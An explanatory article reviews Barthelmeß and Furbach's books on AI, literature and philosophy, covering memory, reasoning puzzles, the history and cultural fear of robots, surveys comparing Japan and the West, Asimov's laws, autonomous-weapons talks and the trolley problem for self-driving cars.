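# Ulrike Barthelmeß and Ulrich Furbach's books on artificial intelligence, culture and the fear of robots

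## What are the two books, and why do they set AI beside literature and philosophy?

Ulrike Barthelmeß and Ulrich Furbach are German authors who have written two books on artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. In both, they set the technology beside novels, paintings and philosophy. *IRobot – uMan* (Furbach and Barthelmess, 2011) starts from the thesis that the history of literature and ideas can help people look at robots without prejudice. Its subtitle translates roughly as "AI and culture: a messy relationship thousands of years old". The second book, on memory, knowledge and thinking, followed in 2019 and was published in English as *A Different Look at Artificial Intelligence* (Barthelmeß and Furbach, 2023). In an English essay published between the two books, "Do we need Asimov's Laws?" (2014), they trace Western unease about robots to the religious idea that people who create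 life trespass on God's work.

Barthelmeß studied German and Romance languages and literature in Munich and Toulouse, worked as a translator, taught German and French at grammar schools, and had a post in a research project on cognition at the University of Koblenz-Landau. Furbach was professor of AI at the same university. He worked on automatic reasoning (programs that draw logical conclusions), robots and question-answering systems, and he founded an AI company, according to their biographical note in the library record of the English edition. She probably contributed most of the literature and he most of the logic, though the 2019 book uses "I" without identifying the speaker. The "I" who studied computer science in the early 1970s is plainly Furbach, and the teacher who cannot believe that a boy from the fifth grade is about to leave school is presumably Barthelmeß.

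### One book by epoch, one by theme

The 2011 book has 126 pages in thirteen chapters and runs mostly in historical order. It opens with the Iliad and the androids of antiquity, then turns to the Golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend, and to the Middle Ages, the Renaissance and the Baroque. The Enlightenment chapter is titled "From creature to creator". Two chapters cover Romanticism, one named after a wooden doll and the other after Frankenstein. The book then covers realism, the wars of the twentieth century, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, cultural differences in how readily people accept machines, and how robots see, hear, touch and reason. The last chapter is titled "Are you afraid of being unmasked as a machine?"

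In the 2019 book, Barthelmeß and Furbach gave up chronological order. After an introduction to AI, each chapter takes a theme (mind and body, time and memory, knowledge, seeing, free will, remembering, humour, consciousness, language) and pairs a technique from computer science with a writer, painter or philosopher who worked on the same theme. The subtitle names three of them: the philosopher Henri Bergson and the novelists Marcel Proust and Vladimir Nabokov. Barthelmeß and Furbach were tempted to include science fiction but left it out because they did not want to discuss the possible consequences of possible developments in a distant future.

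Barthelmeß and Furbach set AI beside literature and philosophy partly for political reasons. In the introduction, they argue that computing has changed life as drastically as the steam engine did, yet people discuss whether machines can think or feel with more emotion than technical knowledge. Since everyone has to live with the results, they want everyone, not just scientists, to be able to join the discussion, which requires an education in both the sciences and the humanities. They disagree with Dietrich Schwanitz, whose *Bildung* (1999) they cite for the view that education means the humanities and the arts. They also point out that artists and philosophers have always taken up new science and developed its ideas further. More practically, they hope that AI researchers might copy solutions from the humanities, as engineers copy them from nature.

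Universität Koblenz-Landau's launch announcement, *Künstliche Intelligenz aus ungewohnten Perspektiven* (2019), identifies two audiences: readers whose main interest is not technical, and scientists whom Barthelmeß and Furbach would like to interest in the humanities.

The English edition presents Barthelmeß and Furbach's arguments, but often not in their own words, which matters to anyone quoting it. The publisher, Springer, ran the German text through the translation program DeepL, and a human reviser then checked it mainly for content. The result is readable but odd in places. An untranslated German error message about an invalid link sits in the middle of the chapter on seeing. In the same chapter, the lateral geniculate body, a part of the brain, appears as the "lateral popliteal tubercle", a mistranslation of its German name, *seitlicher Kniehöcker*, which contains the word for knee.

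### Learning machines, strong and weak

Most of the comparisons rest on a few technical ideas. In machine learning, data shape a program's behaviour, whereas in ordinary programming the programmer writes out every step in advance. Barthelmeß and Furbach stress that nobody can foresee in detail how a machine-learning program will develop.

A neural network is a machine learning system loosely modelled on nerve cells. It consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of its connection, sums the products, and sends a signal onward if the total passes a threshold. Barthelmeß and Furbach describe a single unit that computes the logical "or" of two inputs, x and y. Each input has a weight of 1, and the unit adds −0.5 to the sum. If x is 0 and y is 1, the total is 0.5, which is above zero, so the output is 1. If both inputs are 0, the total is −0.5 and the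 output is 0.

Training a network means changing its weights. To teach it to recognise roses, the trainer feeds in the brightness of every pixel of a picture, compares the output with the right answer (1 for a rose, 0 for anything else), alters the weights by a fixed rule if the output is wrong, and goes on to the next picture. After training, the network can sort new pictures, and its knowledge of roses is spread over all the weights. Networks without any units between input and output can learn only some tasks this way. They cannot compute "one or the other, but not both", a limit that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out in 1969. In the 1980s, a method called backpropagation finally allowed researchers to train networks with hidden layers, which are layers of units between input and output.

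Furbach's specialty, symbolic AI, works differently. The programmer writes facts and rules as logical formulas ("all humans are mortal", "Socrates is human"), and the program derives new facts from them, with every step open to inspection.

Barthelmeß and Furbach also distinguish strong from weak AI. They use "strong AI" for methods that model as closely as possible how humans do a task, and "weak AI" for engineering in which only the result counts, as with an aeroplane that flies without flapping its wings. Others use the terms differently. The philosopher John Searle, for example, used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Barthelmeß and Furbach admit in the epilogue that neural networks fit awkwardly into their scheme. The brain inspired the design, which suggests strong AI. But a person can point to the fur and ears that show a picture is of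 a cat, whereas the networks they describe contain only a mass of numbers.

### Bergson, Proust and remembering

Barthelmeß and Furbach give more space to memory than to any other theme. Bergson (1859–1941) distinguished two kinds. Habit memory holds what people have practised until they can do it automatically, such as reciting a poem. Pure memory holds a person's own past, including things they may never be able to recall again. In his view, the body acts as a filter between this store and the world. In every perception, the body picks out the stimulus that matters for the next movement, and almost at the same time a memory that suits the situation comes up and affects how the person perceives it. Necessity governs the body's selection, as it does in animals, but it constrains the memory much less, because many memories can fit the same situation equally well. Bergson located freedom of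 choice and imagination in this leeway.

Barthelmeß and Furbach illustrate this with a drive home in evening traffic. The narrator is thinking about a text on Bergson and wants an example. While steering the car by habit memory, the narrator considers childhood scenes, journeys and encounters, then chooses a class reunion, with its awkward first hour and slow return of old jokes.

In Proust's most famous scene, by contrast, the narrator of *In Search of Lost Time*, cold and low in spirits, tastes a madeleine (a small shell-shaped cake) softened in tea and feels a sudden happiness. He takes another mouthful to find the cause, then shuts out every other impression and concentrates, but neither helps. He lets his mind rest on something else, tries again, and feels something stir that he cannot place. He is close to giving up when it comes back to him that his aunt used to give him the same cake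 on Sunday mornings in Combray, the town of his childhood.

Barthelmeß and Furbach treat Proust's scene as an example of Bergson's model, though they concede that Proust always resisted the comparison. He had some reason to resist it, because Bergson argues that people can choose among memories, while Proust thought the ones that matter come by chance and nobody can summon them.

The rose network returns a 1 or a 0 when given pixels, but this doesn't explain how a rose could come to mind without any pixels. For an explanation, Barthelmeß and Furbach turn from computers to the brain. Groups of nerve cells fire in rhythm, and in the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolf Singer and his colleagues found evidence that separate regions link up by falling into the same rhythm. In a later experiment, researchers passed a weak alternating current through volunteers' scalps while the volunteers learned lists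 of words. The volunteers recalled more words if the researchers applied the same frequency again during recall. With a different frequency, they did no better than people who had received no current. Barthelmeß and Furbach then return to the madeleine, where a swirl of colours joins the taste, vanishes and comes back, and suggest that Proust may have been describing this process.

The connection between Proust's scene and the experiment is probably not one that a scientist could use. The experiment concerns word lists that people had set out to learn, while the scene concerns a taste that brings back a childhood involuntarily. Nothing in the novel favours rhythm over any other mechanism that might link a taste to a town. The chapter also leaves out work in computer science that is much closer to the madeleine than a program for sorting pictures of roses. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield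 described a network that recovers a whole stored pattern from a fragment of it.

Barthelmeß and Furbach's comparison with Bergson works better when they turn to symbolic AI. A computer can store almost any number of facts, but finding the few that matter at a given moment is difficult. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had to pick the relevant facts out of an enormous collection within seconds. One technique is to use how often words appear near each other. "Axe" appears near "wood" far more often than near "stone", so a program given a question about an axe should look for facts about wood. Bergson asked how a living creature selects, from everything it has experienced, the memory that serves its present action. This is recognisably the same problem, though he offered no procedure for solving it.

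A related comparison, about time, seems only to mislead. Bergson contrasted clock time, which divides into equal units, with *durée* (duration), time as a person lives it. Barthelmeß and Furbach match clock time with programs that number the moments, so that a car's tank can be full at moment 1 and not full at moment 7. They match duration with programs that order events without a clock, as a recipe does: fry the onions until they are translucent, then add the rice. But the steps of a recipe are separate, and Bergson insisted that duration does not come in separate pieces.

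### Four cards and a glass of beer

Barthelmeß and Furbach's most concrete case comes from psychology. In 1968 Peter Wason published a study of a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 5, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to name the fewest cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

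Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. So A needs checking because an odd number might be behind it, and 5 because a vowel might be. K doesn't matter, because the rule covers only vowels. The 4 doesn't need checking either, though it is tempting to check it, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it. Barthelmeß and Furbach say that fewer than 25% of people find the answer, and that students in university logic courses do about as badly.

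Now each card stands for a drinker, with the person's age on one side and the drink on the other. The rule becomes "If a person is under 21, he is not allowed to drink beer." Each card plays the same logical role as before. The ages here are examples.

| Letter puzzle | Drinking puzzle | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A | aged 17 | Yes, the other side could break the rule |
| K | aged 30 | No, the rule does not apply |
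| 4 | lemonade | No, neither possible reverse breaks the rule |
| 5 | beer | Yes, the other side could break the rule |

This time about 75% of people get it right, quickly and with little effort. Barthelmeß and Furbach report that people also do well with rules about precautions, such as "in dangerous situation X, pay attention to Y". They infer that a different part of the brain has taken over, the amygdala, which they describe as responsible for emotions. In their view, people solve such tasks with old and very efficient machinery rather than reasoning in the strict sense. The chapter on free will connects the finding with Bergson, who considered intuition a source of knowledge in its own right, and suggests that a similar feel for situations might one day help a self-driving car interpret traffic rules.

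The jump in scores is good evidence that content matters to human reasoning, but much weaker evidence about emotion. Although the two puzzles share a logical form, in one people test whether a statement is true, and in the other they take the rule for granted and look for someone who is breaking it. Familiarity may also help, since most people have seen a barman ask for proof of age.

Barthelmeß and Furbach base their account of the amygdala's role on a 2002 study by Valerie Stone and colleagues of a patient with brain damage, who did much worse on social rules than on precautions. But the injury affected the limbic system, of which the amygdala is only one part. The result also fits poorly with the claim that the amygdala handles both kinds of rule. According to the English text, the patient did as badly on precautions as on the abstract cards, whereas the study's title refers to a "selective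 impairment of reasoning about social exchange". This may be a translation error.

### Do the parallels explain anything?

Barthelmeß and Furbach are fairly modest about the parallels they draw. They begin the epilogue with the old story of the blind scholars who each touch one part of an elephant and quarrel about what an elephant is. They grant that human and artificial minds may look alike simply because humans build the machines and take themselves as the model. Elsewhere in the epilogue they make the stronger claim that drawing these parallels is a small step towards explainable AI, meaning systems that can justify their decisions in terms people understand. It is hard to see how, since comparing a network with a novelist does not enable the network to explain why it classified something as a cat.

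Some of the parallels are little more than a shared word. In the chapter on humour, "frame" means both the setting by which an audience judges whether a fall is funny or frightening and Minsky's frames, which are data structures with slots to fill in. A program reading about a child's birthday party, for example, gets slots for the present, the clothes and the games. Barthelmeß and Furbach notice the difference themselves, since Minsky's frames are meant to narrow a program's search.

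The chapter on consciousness has a better example. The psychologist Bernard Baars compared the conscious mind to a theatre, in which a spotlight falls on a few actors while a huge audience of unconscious memories sits in the dark. Researchers applied this idea to a program designed for strict logical reasoning, letting it wander across a large store of knowledge as the spotlight wanders over the stage. A person's thoughts might drift in a similar way from a snowstorm to a refrigerator to next week's shopping. In first experiments the program produced combinations that Barthelmeß and Furbach call extremely creative, but it could not yet identify which were worth pursuing.

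## How do the books tell the history of robots, and why do they think people fear them?

Robots in novels and films often go mad or try to rule the world. In *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) ask why, since they believe that the people who built or imagined artificial beings in earlier centuries did not fear them. The essay covers the history briefly and refers readers to the 2011 book for more examples. The 2019 book adds the later history of machines that calculate and reason.

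### From golden handmaids to expert systems

Barthelmeß and Furbach's earliest robots are in the eighteenth book of the *Iliad*. Thetis goes to the workshop of Hephaestus, the lame smith of the gods, to get new armour for her son Achilles. Golden women who can think, speak and work attend Hephaestus there. Barthelmeß and Furbach compare them with the assistance systems in modern cars and aeroplanes. They use "robot" loosely, so they also include Galatea, the ivory statue that the sculptor Pygmalion carved and fell in love with. She came to life after he prayed to Aphrodite, and the couple had a son.

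Leonardo da Vinci designed a programmable vehicle, a lion that moved and roared, and a machine in human form. By the eighteenth century, craftsmen were building mechanical figures that wrote letters, drew pictures or played music. The most famous machine of the period, the chess-playing "Turk" that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770, had a human player hidden inside. It toured Europe and North America, and Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin admired it. By Barthelmess and Furbach's count, more than fifty years passed before anyone exposed it. They suspect that audiences wanted to believe in it, much as the young man in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" cannot see that the woman he loves is an automaton.

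The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz seriously hoped for machines that could reason. He thought that if every concept had a number, philosophers who disagreed could stop arguing and say *calculemus*, "let us calculate". In the 2019 book, Barthelmeß and Furbach trace this idea back to Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Catalan philosopher who wrote terms and logical operators on discs and rotated them around a common centre to draw conclusions mechanically. They also follow it forward to Gottlob Frege's logic and to David Hilbert, who proposed in the 1920s to turn mathematics into a formal system in which mathematicians could prove every true statement. Kurt Gödel showed that this was impossible, but the attempt produced much of the logic that computer scientists later used to represent knowledge.

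In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, and proposed a test. In its usual form, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. AI research became a field under that name at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Early researchers wrote programs for puzzles, chess and mathematical problems, but a program also needs ordinary knowledge of the world to understand a story.

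One way to supply this was a semantic network, an idea that spread from Ross Quillian's work. In Barthelmeß and Furbach's example, an arrow runs from "human" to "mammal" and another from "mammal" to "living being". The network records only once that mammals have lungs, and since Socrates is an instance of "human", a program can follow the arrows and conclude that he has lungs. In the 1980s, expert systems used large stores of specialist knowledge to diagnose bacterial infections (MYCIN) or identify chemical structures (DENDRAL). Researchers argued over whether networks or logical formulas were the better notation, until they realised in the early 1990s that a semantic network is a set of logical formulas drawn as a picture.

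This is the ancestry of symbolic AI more than of AI as a whole. The neural networks behind today's systems owe little to Leibniz.

### Were the ancients really unafraid?

Barthelmess and Furbach find no hint that the makers of these machines, from Hephaestus to the builder of the Turk, expected them to be dangerous. If they are right, the fear of robots is not simply natural and needs a historical explanation.

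The evidence is thin for such a broad claim. It concerns inventors, who tend to like their inventions, and two of them are characters in myths. The choice of myths is a bigger problem, because Hephaestus also made Talos and Pandora, and the essay leaves out both. Adrienne Mayor, a classicist at Stanford, describes them in Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines earliest concepts of artificial intelligence, robots in ancient myths* (2019). Talos was a bronze giant who marched around Crete three times a day and threw boulders at approaching ships, until Medea removed a bolt from his ankle and let out the fluid that kept him alive. Pandora, in Hesiod's version, was an artificial woman whom Zeus sent to punish humans for discovering fire. Her only task was to release a jar of miseries among them.

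Mayor points out that none of the myths about Hephaestus's creations ends well once the beings reach Earth. The golden handmaids don't contradict this, since they never leave the god's workshop. In *Gods and Robots*, writing about her own book, Mayor (2019) adds that Sophocles wrote tragedies about both Talos and Pandora, now lost, and that even when he praised human ingenuity, he warned that it could lead to good or evil.

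Mayor counts anything "made, not born" as technology and expects many scholars of antiquity to reject that definition, as Buozis (2020) notes in a review of her book. But Barthelmess and Furbach need an equally broad definition to include Galatea. They could better defend their view by pointing out that neither Talos nor Pandora malfunctions. Both do what Zeus wants, and people had good reason to fear Zeus. The Greeks could imagine a dangerous artificial being, but in these two stories it doesn't turn on its maker.

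### The Golem pattern

Isaac Asimov wrote his fictional laws of robotics to get away from stories in which someone makes a robot and then has to destroy it, a plot he called the Frankenstein pattern. Barthelmess and Furbach think "Golem pattern" would be a better name. In the best-known version of the golem legend, Rabbi Löw of Prague makes a man out of clay in the late sixteenth century to protect the Jews of the ghetto. The golem does this well, but the rabbi has to deactivate it every Sabbath. When he once forgets, it starts to become a monster and he has to destroy it.

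They object to the name "Frankenstein" because Mary Shelley's novel of 1818 differs from the famous films. Her creature turns violent because nobody accepts it as a human being and Frankenstein refuses it a companion, not because it was evil from the start or because of an error in its construction. This is a fair reading of the novel, and it means that the most famous story of this kind gives little support to the religious explanation that follows.

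### Playing God and breaking looms

In Genesis, the serpent tells Eve that she will be like God if she eats the fruit, and God punishes her when she does. At Babel, people try to build a tower to the sky, and God confuses their language so that they cannot finish it. Barthelmess and Furbach find the same idea in the golem legend, where people who create life put themselves in God's place and suffer for it. They offer this as a hypothesis about Christian culture, extend it to the other Abrahamic religions, and see something similar in Greek hubris, for which the gods punished Prometheus and Niobe.

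The ban on playing God cannot by itself explain why fear came later, because Europeans already knew Genesis when Leonardo designed his lion and when crowds went to see the Turk. The Greek parallel weakens the explanation further, because it places the same idea in a culture that supposedly wasn't afraid of robots. And in Barthelmeß and Furbach's version of the Prague story, the golem is a success until its owner forgets a routine precaution.

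Industrialisation fits the dates better. From the late eighteenth century, people left the countryside for growing cities, working-class living conditions became much worse, and many saw machines as a threat. In England the Luddites destroyed weaving machines and fought the army, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and some Luddites were hanged. *Frankenstein* appeared a few years later, and the tale of Rabbi Löw's golem was not printed until the nineteenth century.

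The Luddites, however, feared losing their livelihoods, not being killed by machines. Barthelmeß and Furbach don't explain how one fear led to the other. A possible link is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are workers who revolt and nearly wipe out humanity. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) suggest that writers have used robots to express mixed feelings about industrialisation and the upheaval it caused. They date the play to 1921, whereas the essay gives 1924.

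### The uncanny valley and wounded pride

Some robots are also unpleasant to look at. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori plotted how familiar robots seem to people against how human they look. The curve rises with human likeness, drops suddenly when the likeness is close but imperfect, and rises again when it is nearly complete. The dip is called the uncanny valley, and it is deeper if the robot moves. Yamaguchi writes in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces* that the idea went untested for several decades, but that recent studies have confirmed the effect in people's ratings of robot faces.

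One of two explanations Barthelmeß and Furbach discuss for the fear of robots is terror management theory, from social psychology. It holds that people cope with knowing they will die by trying to give their lives meaning. In experiments, people reminded of death felt more attracted to those who shared their beliefs and less attracted to those who threatened them. An almost human robot may frighten people because it reminds them of death and is plainly not one of them.

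The other explanation is that people dislike whatever falls between two categories. Leviticus forbids pork because pigs have cloven hooves but do not chew the cud, and zombies are disturbing because they resemble people but are not alive. A lifelike robot falls between people and things, which is more disturbing because the viewer belongs to one of those categories.

Either explanation could account for why people shudder at a waxy face, but neither explains the fear that machines will take over, since machines could do that without faces. The uncanny valley is also an awkward basis for contrasting West and East, because Mori, who proposed the idea, was Japanese.

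Barthelmess and Furbach adopt a broader theory from the historian Bruce Mazlish. Copernicus undermined the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, Darwin the belief in the creation story of Genesis, and Freud the belief that reason rules the mind. Each time, people in the West lost some of their self-regard. Robots now threaten the belief that mind and mechanism are separate, and people resist giving it up. This may explain why many people deny that machines can think, but it explains less well why they expect machines to kill them.

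Turing called this kind of denial the head-in-the-sand objection: thinking machines would have terrible consequences, so people should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He did not consider it worth much discussion. Barthelmeß and Furbach do in their 2019 book, because they often hear similar objections to humanlike robots, and they mention *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. But the comparison is loose. Turing's opponent refuses to believe in thinking machines because the idea is unpleasant, whereas people who fear something like the Terminator think it is possible, and a history of that fear cannot settle whether they are right.

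### Is Japan different?

Barthelmess and Furbach think Japan is at ease with robots because it lacks the sources of fear they find elsewhere in religion, industrialisation and wounded pride. In 2007 the foreign ministry named Astro Boy, the robot hero of a manga series, its envoy for safe travel, and a Japanese city lists him as a citizen. The robotics professor Hiroshi Ishiguro built a copy of himself that can replace him in meetings. Traditional Shinto attributes a spirit to everything, even inanimate objects, and has no rule against acting like God. Japan also escaped the blows to human pride that Mazlish describes, and its industrialisation, which they place mainly after the Second World War, improved people's lives.

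MacDorman and colleagues had already set out the arguments about Shinto and Mazlish, and they tested whether Japanese people really feel differently about robots. They emailed random samples of staff at Indiana University and Osaka University. The 479 participants in the United States and 237 in Japan completed a questionnaire and two implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort words and pictures. In one test, participants press one key for robots and weapons and another for people and harmless objects, and then the pairing changes. Those who associate robots with weapons are faster when the two share a key. Men made up 95% of the Japanese group but only about half of the American one, so the table compares only men.

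| Measure | Japanese men | American men |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, from −3 (people) to +3 (robots) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth towards robots, from −5 to +5 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Robots as threatening (−5) or safe (+5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
| Greater threat, from −3 (people) to +3 (robots) | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| Implicit test: below 0, people seem more pleasant than robots | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Implicit test: above 0, robots seem closer to weapons than people do | 0.15 | 0.23 |

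Barthelmeß and Furbach report that no differences could be proved, but MacDorman and colleagues did find some small ones, not all in the direction the essay predicts. Japanese men felt a little warmer towards robots, but American men were more inclined to rate people as a greater threat than robots. Both groups preferred people to robots, and MacDorman and colleagues concluded that the similarities were more striking than the differences. Barthelmeß and Furbach reply that highly educated university staff may have been the wrong people to test. This is reasonable, and MacDorman and colleagues raise the same doubt, but it leaves the claim about Japan without evidence from the general public. The 2019 book repeats the claim, now about large parts of Asia, without this caveat.

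Surveys of the general public give the religious explanation little support. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries. In Japan, 28% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 29% in Germany, the home of Barthelmeß and Furbach, and 50% in the United States. Israelis (21%) and Turks (26%) were less concerned than the Japanese, which would be surprising if the Abrahamic ban on playing God were decisive. South Korea had the lowest figure, 16%, although Christians outnumber Buddhists there. Language seems to be a better guide than religion. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain are among the more nervous and less excited countries.

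These polls are about AI in general, however, much of which has no body. A 2024 survey in 29 countries included questions about driverless cars and operations performed by robots. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with both, which fits the essay's argument. People were most worried in the Philippines, which is in Asia but mostly Catholic. This is evidence against a simple contrast between East and West, but not against the religious explanation. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes.

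There is also little sign that Shinto beliefs explain Japan's acceptance of robots. Japanese researchers often told MacDorman and colleagues that animism was a reason for it, but none of them admitted to believing in animism. Allen (2026), in *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does*, sees a hint of Orientalism in the theory and notes that nobody cites the Puritans to explain why AI is popular with many Americans.

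The argument from industrialisation is more promising, but Japan began to industrialise in the late nineteenth century, well before the boom that Barthelmeß and Furbach describe. What happened to workers when the robots arrived may matter more. MacDorman and colleagues write that Japanese companies retrained them for other jobs, while American companies more often dismissed them, so the Japanese had less reason to see automation as a threat.

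Unfamiliarity might be another reason people fear robots. A survey of 18,000 adults in nine countries, commissioned by the technology company Hexagon, found that anxiety about robots was highest where robots were least visible (Compare the Cloud, *Robot Anxiety Highest Where Robots Are Least Visible*). But in the university study, people who knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them than people who knew something, perhaps because the first group was thinking of robots in films.

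The contrast with Japan holds up better in fiction, the subject of Barthelmess and Furbach's original question. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes work on Japanese images, which often show a person and a robot looking at something else together, while Western images are more confrontational. Even so, Astro Boy's story begins rather like that of Frankenstein's creature. A scientist builds him to replace a son and then rejects him, but a professor looks after him and he goes on to fight crime.

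## What do the authors say about ethics for machines and their makers?

In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), every robot has to follow three laws. It must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people unless an order conflicts with the first law. And it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first or second. Barthelmess and Furbach object that laws like these imply that robots are dangerous in general. They trace the fear of robots to religion and history and see no real threat behind it, so they conclude that nobody needs Asimov's laws, or at least that nobody needs to teach them to robots. But when they discuss military drones, they say it should be illegal to build or use robots that violate the first law.

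The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what engineers should put into a machine and the other is about what governments should forbid people to make.

### Safe design or written rules?

Barthelmess and Furbach point to cars that keep in lane, brake when they detect an obstacle and steer themselves into parking spaces, and to aeroplanes, where computers do much of the flying. Engineers designed the car functions to prevent accidents, and nobody claimed that they also had to program Asimov's laws into the car. Such machines protect people simply by doing their job properly.

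This is a sensible view of an emergency brake, because the engineers know the hazard in advance. But the brake doesn't really follow Asimov's laws, even implicitly. Many emergency braking systems let the driver override them, which puts obedience above protection, while Asimov's laws put protection first. The brake also responds only to what is in front of the car, whereas the first law forbids a robot to stand by while anyone comes to harm.

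Relying on design alone is harder when a robot can take on almost any task, because nobody can list all the hazards beforehand. In 2024 Google DeepMind described a system called AutoRT, in which language models choose tasks for robots in office buildings. The company gave it a "Robot Constitution", partly inspired by Asimov, with rules against injuring people and against attempting tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Engineers have therefore found a reason to teach robots something like Asimov's laws, but they didn't rely on the rules alone. The robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in view. Those are design measures of the kind Barthelmess and Furbach had in mind.

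### Drones and a ban on killer robots

Military robots are different because their makers intend them to harm people. Barthelmess and Furbach discuss the American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, countries with which the United States was not formally at war. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had documented this covert war, which killed and injured many civilians. Barthelmess and Furbach believe that the world would not have accepted the same attacks so readily from piloted aircraft. If so, robots make it easier to use force illegally or in secret. The two authors also ask whether another country may lawfully help by supplying reconnaissance data or hosting the drones' operators.

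The argument is plausible, though Barthelmess and Furbach offer no evidence about public opinion, and it isn't really about autonomy. They describe the drones as operating "more or less autonomously", but people flew them by remote control and decided when to fire. The strikes carried little political risk because no pilot could be shot down, and that would be just as true of a drone with no AI.

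Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has since considered the question about helpers. In July 2025 it rejected a complaint by two Yemenis over the American base at Ramstein, which relays data for drone missions. The court held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from serious violations of international law, but that the conditions for this duty were not met in this case.

Barthelmeß and Furbach model their ban on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits making and using chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy existing stocks. They admit that a ban on robots would be very difficult to police, since anyone can easily arm a harmless drone. Policing one has become harder since they wrote, because making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous may take only a change of software. Inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a drone will wait for a human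 command, so checking for autonomous weapons is harder than counting shells filled with nerve gas.

Their wording is also broader than most campaigners would want. A ban on robots that violate the first law would cover every armed drone, including those with a human operator, while the international debate is about weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

The 2019 book covers the subject less. Barthelmeß and Furbach report that many AI researchers consider autonomous weapons highly dangerous, and that thousands of scientists and well-known companies have signed a call to outlaw them. They seem sympathetic but don't explicitly endorse the call. Later they say they will discuss such weapons in the chapter on free will, but that chapter doesn't mention them.

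There is still no ban on AI weapons. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting treaty negotiations, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "elaborate" and left open whether the result would be legally binding.

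In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted a clear majority of the convention's 128 parties in favour of binding rules. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block such rules. Barthelmeß and Furbach worried about how to enforce a ban, but governments have not yet agreed on one.

### Can anyone predict a machine that learns?

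The chapter on free will begins with the idea that the past fixes everything that happens. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force and the position of every object at one moment. Barthelmeß and Furbach reply that quantum mechanics allows only statements of probability. They also reject the common opinion that a computer does exactly what its programmers have told it to do, because the programmers of a learning system don't know what data it will receive, and it is hard to see afterwards what it has learned. There are mathematical guarantees that a learning method approaches ideal behaviour, but they hold on average over very many runs and don't ensure much in any single case.

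All this shows that learning systems are hard to predict. But in the chapter's summary, Barthelmeß and Furbach also say that determinism is untenable for autonomous vehicles. That doesn't follow, because a network's weights can stay fixed after training, and the same input will then always give the same output, even if nobody could have predicted it. Such a car would be unpredictable to its makers, but that wouldn't give it free will.

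The unpredictability matters for ethics because if the makers can't foresee what a car will do, it isn't obvious who should answer for an accident. Barthelmeß and Furbach raise the question of liability early in the book but move on to the trolley problem without settling it.

### Five people on the track

A runaway train is heading for five people. Someone at a switch can send it onto another track, where it will kill one person. On a utilitarian view, sacrificing one life to save five is justifiable. On the opposing view, the duty not to hurt anyone is stronger than the duty to rescue, so the person at the switch should leave it alone. Barthelmeß and Furbach ask which of these views a programmer should build into a car. They remark in passing that people rarely ask human drivers such questions.

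Barthelmeß and Furbach quote the ethics commission of the German transport ministry rather than choosing between the two views. The commission published twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, June 2017). It held that engineers should design cars to avoid accidents, but that no standard for weighing the consequences of a crash could replace the judgement of a morally responsible driver. Under its rules, if an accident is unavoidable, a car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

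The commission also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but it added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Barthelmeß and Furbach leave out this qualification, which is closer to the utilitarian view than their account suggests. The commission seems to have meant a policy that makes everyone safer before anyone knows who will be in danger, as opposed to a program that picks out a particular person to die.

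Germany put much of this into law in 2021. Under the amended Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the act forbids weighing them by personal characteristics but does not specify whom the vehicle should hit.

A self-driving car may not need to solve the trolley problem. The person at the switch knows exactly who will die, whereas a car can only estimate probabilities, and it makes its most important ethical choices long before a crash. When a car gives a cyclist more room, it moves closer to the oncoming traffic and so shifts a little risk from the cyclist to other people. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, recommended to the European Commission that dilemmas be handled through principles for distributing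 this kind of risk. This approach seems more useful than the trolley problem because it concerns decisions that cars make every minute.

### Learning before the journey and during it

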